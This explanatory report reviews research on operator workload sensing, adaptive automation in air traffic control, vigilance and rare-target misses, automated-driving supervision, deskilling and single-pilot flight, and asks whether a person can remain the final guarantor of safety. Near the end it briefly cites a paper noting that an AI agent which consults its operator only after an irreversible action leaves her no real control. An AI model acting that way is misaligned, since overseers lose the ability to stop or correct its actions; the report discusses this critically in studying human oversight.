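For calibration, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A classifier selected the features of the theta and alpha rhythms that best distinguished the two samples and gave each a weight. The researchers then set a threshold for each student, balancing the hard windows it correctly identified against the easy windows it wrongly counted as hard.

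On average, the classifier labelled about 75% of the calibration windows correctly. This figure may be slightly too high, because each difficulty level was a single block and neighbouring two-second windows overlapped by 94%. But during the test the software averaged the index over 30 seconds before comparing it with the threshold, which should have removed some of the random errors.

When the index rose above the threshold, the radar screen changed in four ways:

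- The software filtered out alerts that weren't critical.
- It highlighted the label of an aircraft whose pilot was calling, until the student moved the mouse over it.
- Collision warnings appeared as a box shrinking around the label instead of a blinking colour.
- Aircraft that wouldn't enter the sector disappeared.

These changes should have helped the students find the relevant aircraft faster, but did not remove any tasks. The students still had to handle every aircraft.

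Each student worked through two similar 15-minute scenarios, one with the loop on and one in which the software computed the index but did not change the screen. Aricò and colleagues randomized the order. Each scenario had five easy minutes, five minutes of rising traffic, and five hard minutes. They excluded the middle five minutes from the EEG comparison.

| Comparison | Result | p value |
|---|---|---|
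| Activations, hard part against easy part | More in the hard part | 0.04 |
| EEG index with the loop off, hard against easy | Higher in the hard part | 0.03 |
| EEG index with the loop on, hard against easy | No significant difference | 0.65 |
| EEG index in the hard part, loop on against off | Lower with the loop on | 0.04 |
| EEG index in the easy part, loop on against off | No significant difference | 0.95 |
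| Speed of routine actions, loop on against off | Faster with the loop on | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX ratings, loop on against off | Lower with the loop on, but not significantly | 0.068 |

If the results are taken at face value, the loop helped mostly when it should have, and the hard traffic no longer produced a higher index than the easy traffic. Aricò and colleagues write that the TLX ratings confirmed this, but that is an overstatement, because the difference in ratings wasn't significant. The students rated each 15-minute scenario as a whole, though, so the easy minutes may have diluted a real effect.

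The evidence has other weaknesses. All four significant results have p values between 0.03 and 0.045, so none would pass a strict correction for seven tests, which requires a value below about 0.007. The performance score averages the time students took over seven actions, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector, adjusted for the number of aircraft. It doesn't count missed conflicts or wrong instructions. The same EEG index triggered the help and measured its effect. Removing aircraft from the screen might change the brain's response to the picture even if the student finds the work just as hard.

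### Giving work back

In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) used a loop for the opposite problem. Their simulator was so highly automated that the controller mostly had to watch, and the loop gave work back to him when his vigilance seemed low. The trial took place in Forlì, Italy, in November 2017, according to the MINIMA Consortium's *Evaluation Results* (2018).

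Fourteen professional Italian controllers, all men, supervised traffic to and from Munich's two runways. Each did two 45-minute scenarios with about 100 aircraft. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level, and the software issued the commands for arriving aircraft and resolved conflicts. In the other, EEG decided every five minutes whether to keep that level or drop to a lower one. At the lower level:

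- The controller had to accept each aircraft himself and act on predicted conflicts, which the software highlighted.
- His sector got larger.
- Questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.
- An eye tracker checked where he looked, and the software highlighted any aircraft he had ignored for the time it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles.

EEG alone set the level of automation. The eye tracker only directed the controller's attention and provided data for the analysis.

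| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Looks per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 |

The differences in average vigilance, time at low vigilance and looks per second were statistically significant. The difference in TLX ratings wasn't, and Di Flumeri and colleagues didn't test the fall in score. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045).

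It is less clear that the score measured vigilance. To calibrate it, Di Flumeri and colleagues had the controllers watch highly automated traffic for 15 minutes, then labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They also asked two questions about the traffic in the first part to keep the controllers alert. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the start of a session, or the brain activity of someone answering questions. Drift over time can't easily explain the difference between the two scenarios, since both lasted 45 minutes and came in random order. But at the lower level of automation the controllers had to answer questions and use the mouse, so a higher score may only reflect that activity.

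The eye data are inconclusive. Di Flumeri and colleagues planned to treat more looks per second as a sign of vigilance, but when controllers made fewer looks with adaptive automation, the researchers argued that longer looks showed more careful attention. That may be true, but either result could then have counted as support. The faster first looks are better evidence. The highlighting can explain little of this effect, because an aircraft at 250 knots takes about 22 seconds to fly 1.5 miles, and controllers found new aircraft within about five seconds on average.

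The paper's abstract also claims support from performance measures, but Di Flumeri and colleagues later explain that they had none, because they could not score a controller who was only watching. None of the questionnaires showed a significant difference either. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, and had also patented the classifier. Even if the loop kept controllers more alert, it did so by giving them more to do, so it would increase throughput only indirectly, by making a higher level of automation safe to use at other times.

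### When the loop makes things worse

**False alarms** can easily outnumber real ones when overload is rare. They matter more when software responds to them automatically than when they appear on a supervisor's screen, because nobody checks them before the software acts. An unnecessary highlight does little harm, but hiding an aircraft that later turns towards the sector could do much more, whether or not the alarm was false.

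**Delay** comes from averaging the index to keep it steady. Suppose a controller's index jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and her threshold is 0.5. A 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach the threshold, and never reaches it if the peak lasts only ten seconds. If the index jumps only to 0.6, the software takes 22.5 seconds to respond.

The five-minute blocks in the Forlì trial prevented rapid switching but made the software much slower to respond. It lowered the automation if vigilance had been mostly low in the previous block. If a controller's attention dropped in the first half of a block and stayed low, the software would react when that block ended. If it dropped later, the software might not react until the end of the next block. Even with a perfect classifier, the response would come between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes late.

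The switch itself can also add work. In a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) studied this in three experiments with 40 people each, most of them military officers. The experiments used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit work. Participants watched gauges, answered radio calls, balanced fuel between tanks and used a joystick to keep a marker centred, a task called tracking.

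In the first experiment, participants always did the tracking themselves. In the second, the software did it for them in one of two runs. In the third, each session had four five-minute parts, which combined manual or automatic tracking with a light or heavy load from the other tasks. The changes came at fixed times, regardless of anyone's workload.

Automatic tracking did reduce workload overall. In the third experiment, participants rated their workload every minute, and the average was 37% with automatic tracking and 51% with manual. Their hearts also beat slightly more slowly, by about one beat a minute. (Rowan calls this measure heart-rate variability, but the figures are average intervals between beats.)

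However, participants' pupils were wider after a change than before it when Rowan compared 5, 15 or 30 seconds on each side. With 60 seconds, the difference was no longer significant. Rowan concludes that a change can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when the software is taking a task away.

Some of the widening may have other causes. A tone announced each change in tracking mode, the marker changed colour, and at some changes the other tasks also became busier or quieter. Performance didn't differ significantly between the 30 seconds before a change and the 30 seconds after. Rowan notes that the software recorded performance only as five-second averages, which may have hidden brief lapses.

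Six participants in the second experiment also misread whether tracking was manual or automatic. Rowan added training, but in the third experiment 15 of the 40 participants still didn't immediately notice that automatic tracking was on, despite six visible or audible signs. In a simulation, someone who keeps steering a marker that the software already controls only wastes effort. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a controller who doesn't notice that the software has handed conflicts back to her may not act on two converging aircraft that the software is no longer handling.

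A loop triggered by workload makes such mistakes more likely because help arrives at the busiest moment, when the operator has the least attention to spare for a change on the screen. Suppose help saves her 20% of her time, but she spends ten seconds working out what has changed. She breaks even after 50 seconds, so if the peak lasts only 40 seconds, the help leaves her worse off. Rowan recommends handing tasks over gradually and making the change very obvious until the operator has understood it. Another remedy is to switch before the peak, but a sensor that measures present workload can't show that a peak is coming.

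### Sensors against simpler triggers

Traffic data can give that warning. An air traffic service knows from flight plans and radar roughly how many aircraft will enter a sector in the next ten minutes, and software could switch on help while the controller still has time to notice it. This method needs no cap or calibration, and a controller's nervousness can't trigger it by mistake. But it treats all controllers alike, so the software will switch on help at fifteen aircraft for a veteran who doesn't want it, while a tired trainee may already be struggling with nine.

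A performance trigger adapts to the person but, as Di Flumeri and colleagues point out, it responds only after the operator has started to do worse. Aricò and colleagues prefer body signals because sensors record them continuously, without an extra task, and may pick up effort that doesn't yet show in the operator's actions. In practice, these advantages have to outweigh the false alarms and the work of calibrating the index for each person.

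The Toulouse and Forlì trials can't show whether using measured workload to time the changes to the task adds any benefit. Both compared sensor-driven adaptation with no adaptation, so the benefit could have come entirely from the changes themselves. In Toulouse, the students might have worked faster simply because a highlighted label is easier to find. They might have done just as well if the changes had been on all the time, or if the software had made them whenever the number of aircraft passed a fixed limit. Aricò and colleagues warn that permanent help could reduce workload too far, but they didn't test this.

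An earlier trial by Abbass and colleagues, described by Aricò and colleagues, also leaves the question open. Four air traffic experts worked in a simulator for 50 minutes while rules triggered help based on both EEG and traffic data. The experts felt they performed better with the help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the rules combined both kinds of data, the trial couldn't show what the EEG contributed.

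A fair test would give three groups the same help for the same total time and vary only the trigger. One group would get help when their EEG index was high, another when traffic was heavy, and the third at random times. A fourth group with permanent help would show whether switching it on and off is worthwhile. If the EEG group did no better than the traffic group, a service could do without the EEG caps. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a random comparison. They expect random switching to slow the fall in vigilance too, but less effectively. For now, this reasonable guess is the main evidence that the sensor's timing matters.

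### CODA and the capacity question

*Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026 and combined forecasts with sensors. Its software is meant to anticipate problems such as a workload peak and activate AI tools before the problems occur.

*CODA*, a project summary from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, describes software that estimates how demanding a controller's upcoming tasks will be. The researchers check these predictions against her actual workload, attention, stress, fatigue and vigilance, as measured from body signals. The software then moves tasks between her and a digital assistant. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues drew up the rules for adapting the system from earlier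 research and interviews with operational experts.

This design addresses the problem of help that comes too late. It also relies less on the sensors, since a forecast based on traffic can start the help and body signals can correct it for the individual. CODA reports that its final tests, which included a small real-time simulation and an exercise with people in the loop, showed improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but its summary gives no figures to support this. The tests brought the system to level 2 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, where researchers have worked out a concept but are still far from a working product.

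None of these trials led an air traffic service to raise a sector's declared capacity because of a live workload index, and none reports that any service has done so. Such an increase would be hard to justify, because a service declares capacity well before the traffic arrives and would have to rely on the automation's help at every peak. If the index missed an overload or an electrode came loose, the extra aircraft would already be in the sector.

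The gain from better displays alone may also be small. In the invented hour used earlier to illustrate Europe's capacity calculation, 40 flights fill the controller's 42 minutes. If a clearer display saved three seconds per flight, and conflicts grew with the square of the traffic, the limit would rise from 40 flights to 41. A service could count on that extra flight most easily if the display were always clear, with no sensor. Sensors would help to raise capacity only if permanent help did harm, for example by letting the controller's attention drift or her skills fade. That is a serious worry with software that resolves conflicts by itself, but much less so with a highlighted label.

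## Watching for rare failures

Researchers worried about drifting attention and fading skills long before anyone used EEG to monitor controllers. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes the workload in supervisory control as light and boring in routine periods and extremely demanding when action is critical. Safety may depend on whether a supervisor notices one failure in a thousand quiet hours and knows what to do about it, even though her average workload over a shift looks low enough for her to take on more.

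### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators tended to miss faint signals near the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face whose single hand moved in equal steps and occasionally made a bigger jump. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the jumps. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that detections fell by 10 to 15% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Researchers call this fall the *vigilance decrement*.

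A falling detection rate can mean that the watcher has got worse at recognising signals, or that she has become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It defines sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a watcher starts by reporting 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals. The *z* values are +1 and −1, so *d′* is 2. Two hours later she reports 69% of signals and 7% of non-signals, which gives +0.5 and −1.5, and *d′* is still 2. She can tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she speaks up.

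In most vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with detections. Real losses of sensitivity occur mainly when events come at 24 or more a minute and the watcher has to compare each one with something in memory. The decline is greatest for weak signals, while hardly anyone misses a large flashing light, even late in a watch.

Watching isn't restful, either. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is stressful and takes hard mental work.

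### Rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays on the display until the person moves on. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, a baggage screener therefore can't miss a target by blinking, though she may still miss a gun because guns are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background:

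| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets are rare, people tend to give up searching sooner and answer "absent". This is partly due to haste, and they can catch some of their mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer.

Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that participants missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical conditions but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were much more common in the set. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

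People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Time on watch can't explain all of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. Although both groups searched the same number of displays, the group that saw fewer Ts missed a larger share of them. A break may restore a tired screener's attention, but it doesn't change how rarely guns appear.

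After a quarter of the displays, Dewis and colleagues also asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target did little to improve their predictions of misses. They conclude, more cautiously than in their title, that rarity makes minds wander and probably also has some direct effect on misses. Even the effect on mind wandering is uncertain, because it was not clear on displays without a T, which were 90% of what the first group saw.

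### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem gets worse as automation improves. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can, which is mostly the routine work.
2. The operator keeps the tasks they couldn't automate. She also has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.
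3. She is badly placed to check it. People can't watch a display where little happens for much more than half an hour, and she can't verify decisions that a computer makes faster or from more information than she has.
4. To take over, she needs skills that fade without practice. She also needs a current picture of the plant, which comes from working with it. Operators of manually run plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.
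5. She takes over when something has gone wrong, so she may need more skill than before, after less practice.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it themselves, and that their successors won't have those skills.

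Ron McLeod, a retired human factors specialist who spent ten years in oil and gas, describes much the same difficulties in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, published in February 2026. He told Knowable Magazine that he first experienced the change of role in 2022, when he bought a car that could drive itself. The dealer showed him the indicators and the radio but not the automation. Near his home, a 70-mile-an-hour road has a sharp bend where the speed drops to 40. McLeod knows the bend is coming, but he doesn't know whether the car's automation has accounted for it or would slow down for ice, so he has to keep deciding whether to step in. He finds this demanding because the automation is so reliable that his mind isn't otherwise on the driving.

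### Twenty-one collisions on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a supervisor who is watching the road will act. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs didn't involve driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself around a Swedish test track behind a lead car, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes the lead car swerved, revealing either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about three seconds ahead.

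In the first experiment, 30 people got brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest time anyone looked away was almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the object appeared. Only six people steered to avoid it.

For the other 76 the car didn't brake, and they had much more help to stay alert:

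| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Half-hour course, including that the car doesn't detect objects on the road | To look at the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | The same course | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Victor and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

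The reminders did improve attention. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. The five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the object or had realised too late that it wouldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives and found that those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering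 and braking.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do. This is probably right for many of them, but the evidence is less clear than it sounds. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so someone who had just hit a bag might have used trust to explain the crash. Ten of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the object until the lead car swerved. The video showed them facing it when it first came into view, more than ten seconds before impact, so they may have looked at it without seeing it. Looking away also mattered. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the course, 38% glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object.

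The 28% figure also has no comparison group of people driving by hand. The rate on a public road could be quite different, because the participants knew they were on a test track with a safety driver in the back, and some remarked that hitting the object probably wasn't dangerous. Still, 16 of the 60 participants whom the course had explicitly warned about objects in the road hit one after half an hour of faultless automated driving.

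### Regaining understanding

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports on a simulator study in which 32 people were in a car that reached the limit of its automated steering in a curve. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they had to get their hands back on the wheel. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 23 to 34 metres in that time. All 32 drifted out of their lane.

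After a takeover, drivers can get their hands to the wheel quickly, but they can need 15 seconds or more before they watch the road as they normally would, and by then the car has gone another 290 metres. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a sudden failure may not leave the driver time to regain situation awareness, meaning her grasp of her surroundings and of what the automation is doing. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which people also steered less steadily around an obstacle after taking over from automatic steering.

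These times may not apply directly to real roads, where people tend to respond faster than in simulators. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that longer periods of automation seem to worsen later manual driving in simulators, but that nobody knew how far this held in real traffic.

Drivers do much better with an early warning. In a related test-track experiment, the automation prompted drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view, and nobody hit it. But software can only give such a warning if it detects a situation it can't handle. The Volvo drivers faced an object that the automation hadn't detected, so they got no warning and had about three seconds to notice the problem, understand it and act.

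### Fading skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested Bainbridge's claim about practice in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who occasionally fly by hand may therefore still lose the mental skills they need most in an emergency.

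Some evidence now comes from professionals who use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared different patients before and after, so something else may have changed, but a drop of six percentage points within months is worrying.

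In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers, mostly junior, do tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, and those who couldn't scored 67%. One short session can't show what happens over a career, but the result fits Bainbridge's warning that a second generation of operators may never acquire the skill that the first is losing.

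People may also fail to use skills they still have. McLeod cites an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers more than half the time. A supervisor who does this needs a reason to check the AI's answers, which more training in the task itself may not provide.

### Low workload isn't inattention

An operator can have little to do, pay little attention or misunderstand the automation. Each can occur without the others, but a workload measure might register all three as "underload".

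| State | Example | What might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | An alert supervisor on a quiet shift | Workload ratings |
| Inattention | A driver looking at her phone | Eye tracking, missed signals in a second task |
| Poor understanding | A driver watching the bag and waiting for the car to steer | Asking what she expects to happen next, staging a failure |

Nine test drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on a motorway rated their workload at an average of 19% on the NASA Task Load Index. They also had to press a button near each bridge they passed under, and they caught 88% of the bridges, so they were mostly paying attention despite the low workload.

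According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching television on her phone when the test car struck a pedestrian. An eye tracker could have detected her inattention, but it would have given most of the Volvo drivers who crashed a good score for attention in the final seconds. It might have flagged some of them earlier, because Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had shown low visual attention during the preceding half-hour.

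Operators can misunderstand a system even when their workload is high. In the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was closed. The operators, who had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core, feared the system would overfill and cut off the emergency water. McLeod says the plant would have shut down safely if they had done nothing. A headband might have shown correctly that they were working hard, but not that they had misunderstood the state of the plant.

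So returning work to the operator when an EEG index shows a drop in vigilance, as in the Forlì trial, addresses at most the second of these states. Detecting the third requires finding out what the operator expects the automation to do.

### Rotation, practice and planted tests

**Rotation** limits each operator's time on watch. If operators change over every half-hour, nobody reaches the later part of Mackworth's curve. But the person taking over needs time to build up a picture of the situation. With a five-minute overlap, each half-hour of cover takes 35 minutes of staff time, or 17% more. With the 15 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves, it takes 50% more. Rotation also doesn't solve the problem of rare targets, since the next screener is just as unlikely to encounter a gun.

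Bainbridge suggests **manual practice**, either by working by hand for a short period each shift or by using a simulator. An hour of practice in an eight-hour shift takes an eighth of the operator's time. Practice maintains routine skills and should help the operator recognise normal behaviour. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that it should also include diagnosing faults, which ordinary traffic seldom requires. A simulator can supply faults, but only those that someone has thought to program.

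**Planted tests** make targets seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also raised false alarms.

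Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the tests through the work instead. Students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. Airports in many countries already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

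Planted cases take extra time to read. If 3.5 in every 1,000 scans show a cancer, a clinic would have to add about 107 known cancers per 1,000 scans to raise the share with cancer to 10%, which is 11% more work for the radiologist. Having a second person read every scan takes far more time, but it may work at least as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening.

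Planted tests also seem to help only with targets that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had appeared in the tests. Screeners tested with many planted guns may get better at finding guns but not unfamiliar explosives.

The Volvo experiment included something like a planted test for the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Fifteen minutes before they reached the garbage bag, their car drifted into the next lane, and six of them didn't stop it. The drift showed all 16 that the car could fail, yet five still hit the bag. Perhaps their trust had recovered by then, or perhaps they didn't infer from the drift that the car could also fail to detect a bag.

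## Whether a person can remain the final guarantor of safety

Rotation, practice and planted tests can help a supervisor catch more failures, but she can still miss some. Many systems nevertheless treat her as the *final guarantor*, the person expected to prevent harm when every other safeguard has failed.

People who call for "a human in the loop" may mean that a person should be present, that she should have authority over the system, or that others can rely on her to stop a failure that every other safeguard has missed. The drivers on Volvo's test track were present and had authority, since they could steer or brake at any time, but more than a quarter of those whose car didn't brake for them hit the object. This result is compatible with keeping a driver in the car and letting her overrule it, but it shows that having a brake pedal isn't enough to make her a reliable safeguard.

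The operator's authority also depends on when the system consults her. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, points out that an agent which asks only after doing something irreversible has notified her without giving her any control.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Some of the best evidence for keeping people comes from airliners, which in the EU must have two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned Dutch and German researchers to assess whether this would be as safe as keeping both on duty. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

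Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that the main loss when one pilot flies alone would be cross-checking. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. Nobody corrected it until the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers think software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

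A sleeping pilot is also slow to take over. Earlier studies suggest that people can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time. The project's own experiments were more reassuring about grogginess, since crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying. But few pilots took part, and the crew member who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

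Pilots sometimes fall ill, too. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report, cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed or recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. Although the 51 recoveries are impressive, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a database of accidents may leave out charter pilots who felt ill and landed safely.

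Medical incapacitation is very rare. One study found about one case in 22 million flight hours. But in a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness. Even if the true rate is far lower, a second pilot helps with subtle lapses much more often than with medical incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras, eye trackers and heart or brain sensors couldn't yet match a colleague, who can notice odd inputs or a change in skin colour and then ask a question.

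These findings support keeping a second pilot. They are also evidence against relying on any one person, because much of the second pilot's value comes from catching the first one's mistakes. However, they don't prove that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could estimate how much those systems would help.

EASA has paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in the cockpit before it reconsiders, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and act as automatic backups. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the findings, according to the magazine FLYER. A pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* adds that this is "not a final verdict", and AFM's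 *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that Airbus is expected to continue its research. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but it seems right that people who want to remove a working safeguard should have to show that its replacement is as good.

### Different mistakes

A person can be a useful backup even if she makes more mistakes than the software, provided that she makes different ones. Suppose that automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and a backup program misses 1% of those failures. That leaves one accident in a million hours. But if a tenth of the failures come from a bug in code that the two programs share, the backup will miss all of those, and accidents will happen about once in 92,000 hours. A person doesn't run that code, so she might catch some of the failures the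 backup program would miss.

An operator who sees the plant only through its control panel will be misled when the panel is wrong, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. To be independent of the panel, she needs another source of information, such as a window, a telephone or a colleague on the spot.

People can also deal with situations that no designer thought of. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible AI agent might take, so testing before release can't cover them all and someone has to judge the agent's behaviour while it runs. This is a good argument for having a person with authority, but a weaker one for relying on her, because a situation that no designer foresaw is usually one she hasn't practised either.

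The remaining argument for keeping a person as the final guarantor of safety is accountability. A controller can refuse an instruction, explain her decision to an inquiry and, unlike software, be punished by losing her licence.

### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can be misplaced when the person who answers for an accident had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

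Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. She doesn't dispute that the operators made the accident much worse by shutting off the emergency cooling water. But the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that morning. Two days earlier, after a routine test, workers had failed to reopen valves that the backup cooling system needed, and nothing in the control room showed it. The managers had told workers to do such tests in a way that cut corners. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

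Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put a flyable aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. Two pilots were at the controls, and the captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but cross-checking by two and then three people didn't prevent the crash.

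Operators sometimes deserve blame. The backup driver in Uber's fatal crash was watching television, and operators who know they will never have to answer for their mistakes may take less care. This justifies punishing neglect, but not blaming operators for failures they couldn't have prevented. Investigators can tell the two apart by asking whether the operator had correct information, enough time to act on it and a control that worked. If a company can't answer yes to all three before an accident, its operator can't guarantee safety, even if the job description assigns her that role.

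### Rules that assume oversight works

Governments often require officials to oversee the algorithms that help them make decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people are poor at the oversight required, including judging when to override an algorithm. It also found that because the policies are based on the assumption that people can do this well, they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Many policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

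Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports whatever human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then review and approve this justification democratically.

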